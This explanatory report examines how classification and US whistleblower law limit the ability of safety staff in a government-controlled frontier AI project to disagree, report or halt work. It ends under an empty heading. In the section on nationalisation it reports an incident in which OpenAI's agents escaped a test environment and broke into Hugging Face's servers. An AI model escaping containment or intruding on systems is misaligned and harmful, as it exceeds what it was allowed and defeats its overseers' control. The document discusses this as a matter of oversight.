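# Protecting dissent and the power to halt work in a government-run AI project

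## What a government-run AI project would be, and why its safety staff might go unheard

In a government-run AI project, a government owns, directs or classifies the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The staff may be officials or contractors. The United States has not gathered its leading AI work into a single such project, but it buys frontier models for classified use, tests new ones against secret criteria, and threatens to compel a company that sets conditions on its technology. Any such project would employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its AI systems.

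At a private company, safety staff who think managers are ignoring a danger can publish their findings, resign with an open letter or talk to a reporter. In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn. Confidentiality agreements and the fear of losing a career already make these options harder to use. Classifying the work removes most of them. A person who gives classified information to a reporter risks prison, and one who resigns is still bound by a secrecy agreement. Staff then depend on the channels the government provides for raising concerns.

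### Forms of government control

The loosest arrangement is a classified contract, under which a company builds and owns the model and agencies use it for secret work. Anthropic, for example, has supplied its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies since November 2024, according to the German broadcaster DW, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a $200 million contract to prototype frontier AI. Much of the training can stay unclassified, so many of a supplier's safety staff keep their ordinary outlets for raising concerns, though those assigned to classified work do not.

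President Trump tightened the terms in June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a directive on the use of AI in defence and intelligence. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that he ordered agencies to drop any supplier that seeks to limit what officials may do with its models, but that there may be a waiver for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model in use at the National Security Agency (NSA). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must also ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on. This would keep a unit from losing a tool in mid-operation because a supplier has changed its mind. But a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw after delivery would need the same approval to withdraw or patch the model.

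Some government testing of AI is also classified. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process". The process is meant to measure how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) of the order bars reading the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance.

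*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points to gaps that could follow if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also describes a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as keeping a system's behaviour in line with human values, towards security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. The distinction matters to safety staff because a model that deceives its operators but has unremarkable hacking skills could fall below the threshold.

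The scheme is also more secret than its classification requires. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework governing the reviews is unclassified and still unpublished, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Only participating companies would see the details, according to The Morning Dispatch's *the new secret white house ai rulebook*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1, 2026, and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The classified assessment does provide a review from outside the company, but Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026),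 objected that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no experts from outside the government to catch its errors.

Under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, the president can go further and direct private industry for national defence. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the powers such an order might use. The government can clearly require a supplier to fill its orders first. It can arguably demand the existing model without the company's contractual restrictions, though this is contested. Forcing a company to retrain a model to remove its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks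 like a new product, and the act does not clearly cover products that a company does not make.

Courts have hardly tested these broader powers. Rozenshtein also argued that Hegseth did not need to win a case, since a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behaviour. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that Trump had pointed to the same act in September 2026 as a means of reining in AI, and that it was due to expire in December. A House bill, which the Congressional Research Service described in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would extend the act by five years.

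The government has already used a different law to halt access to AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control rules, and within ninety minutes the company had suspended two of its models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30. Officials can therefore stop a frontier model very quickly, but that doesn't mean an engineer lower down could persuade them to do it.

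A single centralised project, in which one public body would hold the computers, the models and the staff, remains a proposal. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human-level abilities, and a 2025 design study considered how a centralised project might be organised. But a government could direct frontier AI without founding such a body. A company might keep its name and shareholders while officials made the decisions that matter for safety, through classified contracts, secret tests of each new model and a standing threat to compel it.

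### The dispute over nationalisation

The main argument for a government project is that a technology as dangerous as a weapon should be controlled by an elected government, not by competing owners. A company that delays a release for further tests may lose its lead to a rival. A public project without domestic rivals could take the time to run those tests, and a state could better protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, from foreign spies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argued from the left that AI's owners hold a weapon of mass destruction and are embedding it within the security state, so the public should seize their companies rather than rescue them. The case for public ownership is stronger than the case that a government would be more cautious. Officials who believe they are racing China have their own reason to skip a test, and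 ending competition at home would not remove it.

The main argument against a government-run project is that the government would build the technology, judge its safety and decide what the public learns about it, while also commanding the police and the army. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer placed the proposal in a long series of calls to centralise powerful technologies in the name of safety or security. A recent incident gives the objection some support. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Protect Democracy pointed out in its complaint that by August 26 the public had a 37-page technical report from OpenAI and a separate analysis by two independent organisations,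 METR and Redwood Research, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. OpenAI chose to publish its report and invite the investigators, so private ownership does not guarantee such openness. In a classified project, though, a company willing to publish might have no right to do so.

Both arguments leave a need for channels of dissent. Supporters of nationalisation rely on the government to notice danger and act on it, which it cannot do if its own experts go unheard. Opponents will want some check to remain if nationalisation goes ahead.

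### How secrecy shrinks the audience

Classification is the government's decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels. Information is Confidential if its release could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. A security clearance is official permission to see information up to a given level, and the government can suspend or revoke it. About 4.2 million people in the United States were eligible for access in 2019, but a listener needs more than a clearance, so an evaluator with a warning can't take it to just any of them.

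Two further restrictions reduce the number of people with access. The first is the compartment, a category of information with its own list of people who may see it. Intelligence agencies use compartments to protect sources and methods, and the military runs comparable "special access programs". A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to either. Someone must formally add the person to the list, often after a briefing and another signature. The second is need-to-know, which means that someone who already has access to the information must decide that the newcomer requires it for an official task. Two engineers with the same clearance, working at neighbouring desks, may therefore be barred from discussing their work with each other.

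Compartments harm a technical warning more than the loss of a public audience does. A claim that a model has become dangerous usually rests on a disputed measurement, and the person making the claim needs colleagues who can repeat the test or have seen a similar result elsewhere. Compartments can keep these people apart. They may also exclude the company's own directors, its lawyers and most of its safety researchers. The person who rules on need-to-know may be the manager whose decision the warning challenges. That manager can shut out a critic without acting in bad faith, because "she has no need to know" is an ordinary answer.

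Governments have real reasons for these rules. An enemy who read that a model can break into a certain kind of power-station controller would know which controller to attack, and a full account of how evaluators got past a model's safeguards is close to a set of instructions for doing the same. Stolen weights cannot be recalled. Obama's order forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment, but in practice the officials doing the classifying are the first to apply that prohibition.

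So the difficulty is finding listeners who can keep the secret and also have the independence and expertise to act on what they hear. What they could do depends on the kind of action the employee wants.

### Disagreeing, reporting and stopping

Discussions of "speaking up" tend to conflate three kinds of action that need different powers. One is internal disagreement, in which an employee tells the decision-makers that they are wrong. Secrecy is a small obstacle here because everyone involved can already have access to the information. The employee needs a competent answer, preferably from someone other than the manager being criticised. The manager can still go ahead after considering the objection and replying to it thoughtfully.

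An employee can report a concern to an outside authority that the project's managers do not control, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general, an official within an agency who investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. The recipient needs the right clearances, and the employee needs protection from reprisals such as dismissal or the loss of a clearance. The law forbids punishment for some reports, called protected disclosures, depending on what they contain and who receives them. An investigation can expose a decision, at least to people with clearances, but it rarely does so within a week.

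A worker with the power to stop work can halt an activity before anyone agrees that she is right. That makes the power valuable in an emergency, and it is why managers with a deadline resist it. The power is also narrow, since an engineer might have the authority to pause a training run and still have no right to tell Congress why she did so.

A project can provide one of these and none of the others. An agency may advertise a complaints hotline but have no way to delay a dangerous test. The best-known act of dissent in the Manhattan Project shows what happens when staff can only disagree.

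### The Szilard petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had helped to start the American atomic bomb programme by drafting the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. In 1945 he was working at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the secret Manhattan Project to build the bomb. Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build one. After Germany surrendered that May, they argued about whether to use the bomb on Japan.

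Szilard first tried to go around the chain of command. He had arranged to see Roosevelt, who died before the meeting. President Truman's staff sent him to James Byrnes, the future secretary of state. Byrnes met him and two colleagues in South Carolina on May 28 but was not persuaded. An intelligence agent working for General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, followed the three scientists on the trip. In June a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the War Department to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. A panel of four senior project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, advised that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

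Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman. His July 3 draft opposed any use of atomic bombs in that phase of the war, but he softened it to win more support. The final text, dated July 17, the day after the first nuclear test, had seventy signatures, including his own. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan and Japan had still refused to surrender, knowing those terms. Even then, they wrote, he should weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard had also sent copies to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer opposed circulating them there.

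Some signers wanted the petition to go through official channels, so on July 19 Szilard gave it, in an envelope addressed to the president, to Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago work. On July 24 Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, an officer under Groves, along with a poll of 150 Chicago scientists. In the poll, 46 percent favoured a military demonstration in Japan and a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Nichols forwarded the papers to Groves on July 25, the day the Army issued the order to drop the first bomb. Groves kept them until August 1, then sent them to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war.

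Szilard's petition went no further. A War Department memorandum of May 1946 gives the reasons: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the president was abroad, and forwarding the petition would serve no useful purpose. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, eighteen days after Szilard had handed over the petition.

After Hiroshima, Szilard wanted to publish his petition. It contained no technical description of the bomb, whose existence was already front-page news. In late August, Manhattan Project officers told him that the petition was classified Secret and warned that he could lose his job and be prosecuted under the Espionage Act if he published it. The public did not see the petition for more than a decade.

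Prompt delivery would probably not have changed Truman's decision. His advisers had considered and rejected a demonstration, and the seventy signers in Chicago offered no new facts about the weapon. Their petition also concerned the use of a bomb that worked as intended, whereas an AI evaluator is more likely to report that a system does not behave as its managers believe. The way officials handled the petition is a closer parallel to an AI project. Everyone who received it worked for the programme or department that the signers were challenging, and none of them had a duty to deliver it by a certain date or to answer it. The signers had no power to delay anything and no independent authority to turn to, since only a few leaders in Congress knew the project existed. Officials could then use classification to hide that anyone had objected.

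### An evaluator with two days left

Suppose that an evaluator works for a company under contract to a government-run AI project. The company is training a new model in a secure government data centre, and the training run has its own security compartment. Under the project's written rules, the model crosses a danger threshold if it can break into a well-defended network without human help, and the team must then run a longer follow-up test before training continues.

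On a Tuesday evening, the evaluator finds that the model has crossed the threshold. On Thursday, senior officials will hold a milestone review to decide whether to begin the next, much larger phase of training. The follow-up test takes four days. Her managers tell her that the result comes from a single run, that an earlier alarm of this sort was a software fault, and that they will schedule the follow-up for the week after the review. They do not order her to hide anything, but the slides for Thursday will describe testing as "ongoing".

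They could be right about the software fault, and she cannot rule it out alone. The colleague who could best help her is a specialist at another laboratory who is not on the compartment's access list. Her company's general counsel is not on the list either. She does not know whether her result counts as evidence of wrongdoing, of danger or of a disagreement over scheduling, and the law may treat these differently. Her employer can move her to other work, and the government can suspend her clearance, which she needs to do her job.

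She might ask for a written technical review of the decision to postpone the test, take the result to an inspector general or to Congress, or try to delay the next phase until the test is done. If her warning moved as slowly as Szilard's petition, which took thirteen days to get from Chicago to the office of the secretary of war, it would arrive a week and a half after the larger training run had begun.

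## Working out which existing laws protect staff from reprisal

Suppose the evaluator takes her test result to an inspector general. A month later, her managers reassign her and the government suspends her clearance. Whether she can contest either step depends mostly on who employs her. Congress has written separate laws against reprisal for civil servants, intelligence staff, contractors and the armed forces, and a government-run AI project would probably include people from all four groups.

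The laws share a basic structure. To be protected, an employee must report one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger to one of the listed recipients. She must reasonably believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right. If she shows that the report contributed to her punishment, the employer can usually still win by proving that it would have punished her anyway. The laws differ in how strong that proof must be and who judges it. An independent board judges it for most civil servants, while an intelligence officer depends largely on the agency that punished her.

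### The same report from five posts

The table lists five jobs the evaluator might hold when she makes the same report. "Danger" means a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

| Post | Governing law | What she may report | To whom | Deadline for a reprisal claim | Who decides | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant in an ordinary department | Whistleblower Protection Act (5 U.S.C. 2302) | Breach of a law, rule or regulation; gross mismanagement; gross waste; abuse of authority; danger | Almost anyone if unclassified; if classified, an inspector general, the Special Counsel, a designated official and, in some cases, Congress | Three years to complain to the Special Counsel; 30 days to appeal a dismissal directly | Merit Systems Protection Board, then a federal appeals court | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
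| Employee of an intelligence agency | 50 U.S.C. 3234 (job) and 3341(j) (clearance) | Much the same list | Director of National Intelligence, agency head, inspectors general, congressional intelligence committees | None in section 3234; 90 days to appeal a clearance decision | The agency, after an inspector general's review; an outside panel may advise | Whatever correction the agency accepts; in clearance cases, damages up to $300,000 |
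| Contractor at a national laboratory | 10 CFR 708; also 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Substantial breach of law; danger to workers or the public; fraud, gross mismanagement or waste; abuse of authority | Energy Department officials, members of Congress, her employer | 90 days under Part 708; three years under section 4712 | Energy Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals; under section 4712, the agency head and then a court | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs; damages under section 4712 |
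| Employee of an AI company on a classified contract | 10 U.S.C. 4701 (defence) or 41 U.S.C. 4712 (civilian); 50 U.S.C. 3234(c) for intelligence work | Misconduct connected with the contract; danger | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, company compliance staff; a shorter list for intelligence work | Three years; none in section 3234 | Agency head, then a federal court; no court for intelligence work | Reinstatement, back pay, damages; for intelligence work, whatever correction the agency accepts |
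| Military officer | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Breach of law or regulation; gross mismanagement or waste; abuse of authority; danger; threats of serious violence | Any member of Congress, inspectors general, chain of command | One year | The head of her military service's department, after an inspector general's investigation | Correction of her record; discipline for the person responsible |

These procedures all begin after the punishment, and most take months, so they can't get the follow-up test done before Thursday's review. Their value is in reassuring employees beforehand, since someone who believes a report will end her career may not make it.

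### Danger, a broken rule or a management disagreement

The phrase "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" appears in some form in all of these laws and seems to fit an AI evaluator well, but judges have not treated every alarming prediction as such a danger. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears many civil service cases, considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, had told the Washington Post that understaffing was making parks and roads less safe. The department dismissed her in 2004, and she won reinstatement only in 2011.

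The evaluator would have a strong case on seriousness and a weaker one on the other criteria. The model she is evaluating can break into a defended network, but it is inside a secure data centre and has harmed nobody. Her managers could argue that the danger depends on an escape that may never happen.

She has a better argument if she can point to a broken rule. The project's written rules require the follow-up test before training continues. If those rules are federal regulations, starting the next phase without the test violates a regulation, and she does not have to prove that a disaster is near. If they are only part of an internal plan, her managers can describe the delay as a scheduling decision. That could defeat her claim at an intelligence agency, because the protections there exclude policy disputes and management disagreements, according to the Congressional Research Service report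 *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024). The Whistleblower Protection Act has a milder exclusion, which covers objections to lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that they also reveal one of the wrongs listed in the Act. A project could therefore strengthen its staff's position considerably by issuing its danger thresholds as binding regulations.

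The evaluator's job is to find danger, which also affects her legal protection. The military statute expressly protects reports that a service member makes in the normal course of duty. Civil service law protects them too, but it requires additional proof of retaliation from people whose principal job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. An evaluator could argue that this requirement does not apply to her because she measures a machine's abilities and does not investigate misconduct. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

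### Civil servants and their weakening job protection

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 gives the evaluator fairly strong protection if she works for an ordinary department such as Commerce. She can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that investigates reprisals. If that office closes her case, or has not acted after 120 days, she can take the claim herself to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals. Her department must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have moved her anyway. The Special Counsel can also ask the board to suspend a transfer or dismissal for 45 days while it investigates.

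The act might protect few people in a secret AI project. It excludes the CIA, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies by name. It also lets the president exclude any other agency or unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, as long as he does so before the disputed personnel action. A project inside the NSA would be excluded from the start. A project inside the Commerce Department should be covered, although the president might be able to exclude a unit that guards model weights against foreign spies.

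Job classification can have the same effect. The act does not cover positions that the government has removed from the competitive service because of their "confidential, policy-determining, policymaking, or policy-advocating character". The statute for intelligence employees contains the same exception, according to *Selected Excerpts*, a collection of the laws as they stood in 2018 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, finalised a new category called Schedule Policy/Career for career staff who influence policy. It expected about 50,000 positions to move into this category. People in these positions lose the right to appeal a dismissal to the board, and their own agencies become responsible for preventing reprisals. An official who sets danger thresholds, or advises on whether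 a training run should continue, could plausibly count as influencing policy.

The bodies that enforce the act have also lost some of their independence. In 2025 President Trump removed the head of the Office of Special Counsel and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. For several months the board lacked the quorum it needs to decide appeals, which weakened the protection staff get from the right to bring a claim.

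The administration has dismissed some officials by relying on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution instead of the ordinary civil service procedures. The full Federal Circuit agreed to hear a challenge to this practice (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In December a judge allowed a separate case by an immigration judge to go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). Both cases are about the power to dismiss rather than whistleblowing itself. But if the government wins a broad ruling, officials could dismiss some staff without giving a reason that a board or court could test, which would make a hidden reprisal much harder to expose.

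Secrecy agreements may also put pressure on staff. Federal law already requires the government's nondisclosure agreements to preserve employees' whistleblowing rights. In September 2026, while the administration was considering a large expansion of these agreements, Democrats from Virginia proposed letting whistleblowers sue if they were disciplined for breaking one (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

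### Intelligence staff and a panel that can only recommend

Intelligence staff gained protection from reprisal late and in stages. A 1998 law gave them a procedure for taking an "urgent concern" to Congress, but DeVine noted that it offered no specific protection against reprisal. President Obama first provided such protection in 2012 through Presidential Policy Directive 19. Congress put the directive's main provisions into statute in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018.

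Section 3234 of title 50 now forbids intelligence agencies to punish employees for lawfully reporting a legal violation, mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority or a danger. The standard is slightly stricter for contractors, who are protected for reporting mismanagement only if it is "gross". In the 2018 text, the permitted recipients include inspectors general, the head of the agency and members of the congressional intelligence committees, but not an employee's own supervisor, whom most evaluators would tell first. Obama's directive does cover reports to supervisors in the direct chain of command.

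Section 3341(j), which protects clearances, is narrower than section 3234, which protects jobs. In the text that ODNI reproduced, section 3234 covers an employee who makes a lawful report directly to a member of an intelligence committee. Section 3341(j) covers a report to Congress only if she follows the urgent-concern procedure. An evaluator who got the procedure wrong might therefore be able to challenge a demotion but not the loss of her clearance, which would hurt her more.

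Enforcement is weaker still, because Congress left it to the president to enforce section 3234 and gave employees no right to sue. According to ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?*, an employee first reports the reprisal to the inspector general of her own agency or department. Once she has exhausted that review and received a final written decision, she has 60 days to ask the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community for an external review panel.

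An employee has no right to a review panel, because Section 3236 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title lets the Intelligence Community's inspector general decide whether to convene one. That inspector general normally chairs the panel and picks two other inspectors general from a list of eleven departments and agencies. An inspector general cannot review a decision by his or her own agency. The panel has 270 days to finish. If it finds a reprisal, it may recommend that the agency return the employee to roughly the position she would have held without the reprisal. If the reprisal affected her security clearance, the panel may recommend only that the agency reconsider her eligibility for the clearance, "consistent with national security".

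The agency head then has 90 days to give the recommendation "full consideration" and tell the panel what he or she has done. The Director of National Intelligence must notify the president if the agency fails to reply, but the agency may reply that it has done nothing, and the statute provides no penalty for refusing the recommendation. If everyone used the full time allowed, the agency would answer a year after the panel was created, not counting the time taken by the earlier review.

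This design has a reasonable argument behind it. Inspectors general already hold clearances and know how intelligence agencies work, and a panel of three from other agencies is less likely to protect a colleague. An agency head who is responsible for the nation's secrets may also need the last word on who sees them, but that argument applies much better to clearances than to salaries or job titles. In *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) objected that enforcement rests with the same people who allowed the retaliation, and proposed independent adjudicators with the power to grant relief.

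Courts have recently required some process for intelligence officers in a different kind of case. In July 2026 a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit upheld an order that the CIA and ODNI must let certain officers appeal their dismissals over their work on diversity and accessibility, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The order does not require the agencies to reinstate the officers.

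### Contractors, whose rights depend on the customer

National laboratories such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge belong to the Energy Department, but contractors run them and employ most of their scientists. The department's rule, Part 708 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, protects these employees when they report dangers, fraud or substantial violations of law to the department, a member of Congress or their employer. It also protects them when they refuse work that they reasonably fear will seriously injure them, their colleagues or the public, provided they first ask their employer to remove the danger and report the matter within 30 days of refusing.

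Someone who suffers a reprisal has only 90 days to complain. An administrative judge in the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals can hold a hearing, and the contractor must meet the same demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence that a federal department faces. Of the five posts, this one comes closest to having a right to refuse dangerous work. But Part 708 binds the contractor as an employer, and the department decides disputes over its security clearances under a separate rule, Part 710.

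If the evaluator works for an AI company, her rights depend on which agency is the customer. She would use 10 U.S.C. 4701 on a contract with the Army and 41 U.S.C. 4712 on a contract with a civilian department. Under either law she complains to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then has 30 days to order relief or refuse it. If the agency refuses, or takes too long, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

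Neither law protects a contractor's employee for a report that concerns an intelligence agency's activities or contains information she discovered while working for one. The NSA uses frontier models and sets the secret benchmarks for testing them, so this exception covers some of the government's most sensitive AI work. If a company moved an evaluator from an Army project to an NSA project, she would lose her right to a jury trial, even if she kept testing the same model. She would have to rely on section 3234 and the discretionary panel.

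The way the government buys AI may also leave some staff unprotected. The contractor laws refer to contracts and grants, but Anthropic's $200 million defence award in 2025 was an "other transaction agreement", which Congress created as a flexible alternative to ordinary contracts and grants. A court might read the laws broadly enough to include such agreements, but an employee would have to win that argument before anyone considered her complaint.

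Another weakness of Section 3234 is its exception for some government orders. Under the text in ODNI's collection, a company may not punish an employee at an agency official's request unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" within the official's authority. An official could order the company to take the evaluator off the project, and the company could argue that it had no choice. The government needs some power of this kind, for example to remove a suspected spy at once, but the exception gives the company a defence without requiring the official to show that the order had an honest purpose.

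### The contractor bill of 2026

Congress has spent much of 2026 trying to close some of these gaps. On April 29 the Senate passed S. 874, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act. Its sponsor, Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, said that loopholes had let federal officials retaliate against contractors' employees without any accountability. The bill's text and his statement are in that day's Congressional Record (2026).

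The bill would remove officials' authority to ask a contractor for a reprisal, and the head of the agency could propose discipline for an official who made such a request. Companies could not use nondisclosure or arbitration agreements to remove these protections. The bill would also protect an employee who refuses an order to break a law, rule or regulation related to the contract. This would protect the evaluator if a manager ordered her to certify a test that had not taken place and the certification was legally required. It would not entitle her to refuse a lawful but reckless order.

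The Senate bill's most important change for a secret AI project is to strike the subsections that exempt intelligence work from sections 4701 and 4712. The bill also names intelligence agencies in its definition of a "protected individual", but it clumsily lists them among the contractors instead of the contractors' customers, so most of the practical effect would come from removing the exemptions. The bill doesn't change section 3234, so the exception for nondiscretionary directives would remain there, but contractors' employees on intelligence work would gain a better law to use instead.

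On May 21 the Senate passed a nearly identical bill, S. 4631, with the same coverage of intelligence work (congress.wiki, 2026). On July 20 the House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, which kept the other main reforms but left the intelligence exemptions in place (Congressional Record). Neither of the members who spoke in that day's short debate mentioned the difference.

On December 2 the House passed S. 4631 with an amendment, which sent it back to the Senate (Bureaucracy Times, *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote*, 2026). Both chambers thus support stronger protection for contractors' employees in general, but their drafts differed on protection for the people most likely to work on a classified AI system. If the final text follows the House's July draft, an evaluator on an NSA contract will gain almost nothing. The bill will lapse if the chambers do not agree before this Congress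 ends in early January 2027.

### The military officer's wider choice of listeners

A military officer has more freedom to choose whom to tell. Under 10 U.S.C. 1034, nobody may restrict her from communicating with any member of Congress or an inspector general, unless the communication is unlawful. Secrecy rules still apply, so she could not describe a classified test to a member or staff assistant who lacks the necessary access. The statute also protects complaints within the chain of command. Its unusually broad definition of reprisal includes an investigation that a superior opens mainly to punish or harass her, and a superior's failure to act on known harassment by subordinates.

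The remedy stays inside the military. An inspector general investigates, and the civilian head of her service's department, such as the secretary of the Air Force, decides whether to correct her record or discipline the person responsible. She can appeal to the secretary of defense. She cannot sue her commander for damages, and much of the harm to a military career is hard to reverse. A board can remove a bad evaluation from her file years later, but it can't easily give her the command she would have held in the meantime.

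### Why a lost clearance is so hard to challenge

In all five posts, the government can end an employee's classified work without dismissing or demoting her, by suspending or revoking her clearance. A federal agency may then remove her because she no longer meets the requirements of her job, and a company may have no unclassified work to give her. Her employer can truthfully say that it acted because she had lost the clearance. To win a reprisal claim, she must usually challenge the clearance decision itself, and courts largely refuse to hear such challenges.

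The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a security clearance, citing criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, and removed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Court had to decide whether the board could examine the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance, or only the removal.

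The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not examine the reasons for denying a clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a clearance decision is a prediction about what a person might do with secrets, and that outsiders are poorly equipped to review it. Agencies grant a clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, so they resolve doubts against the applicant. A board that required the agency to prove its case would reverse that presumption. The Court also relied on the president's authority as commander in chief. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance, whether the agency had denied one and whether it had followed its own procedures.

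Egan had not alleged retaliation for whistleblowing, but the Federal Circuit applied the same rule to an employee who did. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), it held that the board could not consider a claim that the department had suspended a clearance as a reprisal. A civil servant may therefore have strong rights against a retaliatory transfer but no independent hearing on the loss of her clearance, even if that loss ends her career. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), the same court extended *Egan* to employees who held "sensitive" positions but did not need access to classified information.

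Other rulings have left small openings. In *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the appeals court in Washington, DC, allowed an FBI employee to continue a discrimination claim. He could not challenge the bureau's decision to investigate his clearance, but he could try to prove that colleagues had knowingly given false information to the security officials. If a manager invented a security concern about an evaluator, the false report might likewise be easier to challenge than the decision that relied on it. The evaluator would still need evidence of the lie, which might be in classified files.

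Congress tried to fill part of the gap with section 3341(j), which forbids retaliatory clearance decisions throughout the government. But it kept appeals within the executive branch, and the section creates no private right to challenge the merits in court. To defend itself, the agency needs only a preponderance of the evidence, showing that its account is more likely than not, rather than the clear and convincing evidence required in a civil servant's ordinary reprisal case. The reviewer must also give "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat to national security.

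Lawyers disagree about how much more Congress could do. Blackmun wrote that courts hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that a statute could authorise outside review. The executive branch has tended to hold that the Constitution gives the president power over clearances, so Congress could not simply hand that power to judges. A compromise would let a court decide only whether retaliation took place and award money if it did, leaving the agency free to withhold the clearance. Even then, the judge would have to consider whether the stated security reason was genuine, which is close to the inquiry *Egan* forbade. The prospect of an award would still give managers a reason not to retaliate, even if the evaluator never returned to her project.

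Recent revocations of security clearances have tested how far *Egan* reaches. In January 2025, President Trump ordered that clearances be revoked for dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter during the 2020 election campaign. In March he ordered the same for a group that included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the intelligence whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In December, federal district judge Amir Ali temporarily blocked the revocation of Zaid's clearance. Ali treated it as punishment for representing disfavoured clients, imposed without the usual individual assessment.

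The ruling also matters to whistleblowers, because an employee with a classified complaint may need a lawyer who has a clearance, and a government that can revoke that clearance at will can leave her without such a lawyer. Zaid could point to a public presidential order, but an evaluator is more likely to receive a letter from a security office that cites doubts about her judgement. Another public dispute began in August 2026, when Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, said he would sue to recover his clearance, as reported in the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

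Judges can be much less deferential when the government does something other than revoke a clearance. Also in August, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally blacklisted Anthropic, and wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Ahmadi, 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*). Because that case concerned the treatment of a company, *Egan* was not the obstacle it would be for an individual who had lost a clearance. The government might therefore lose in court if it punishes an AI developer for its objections, but win if it removes the developer's evaluator from a classified project.

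### How often reprisal claims succeed

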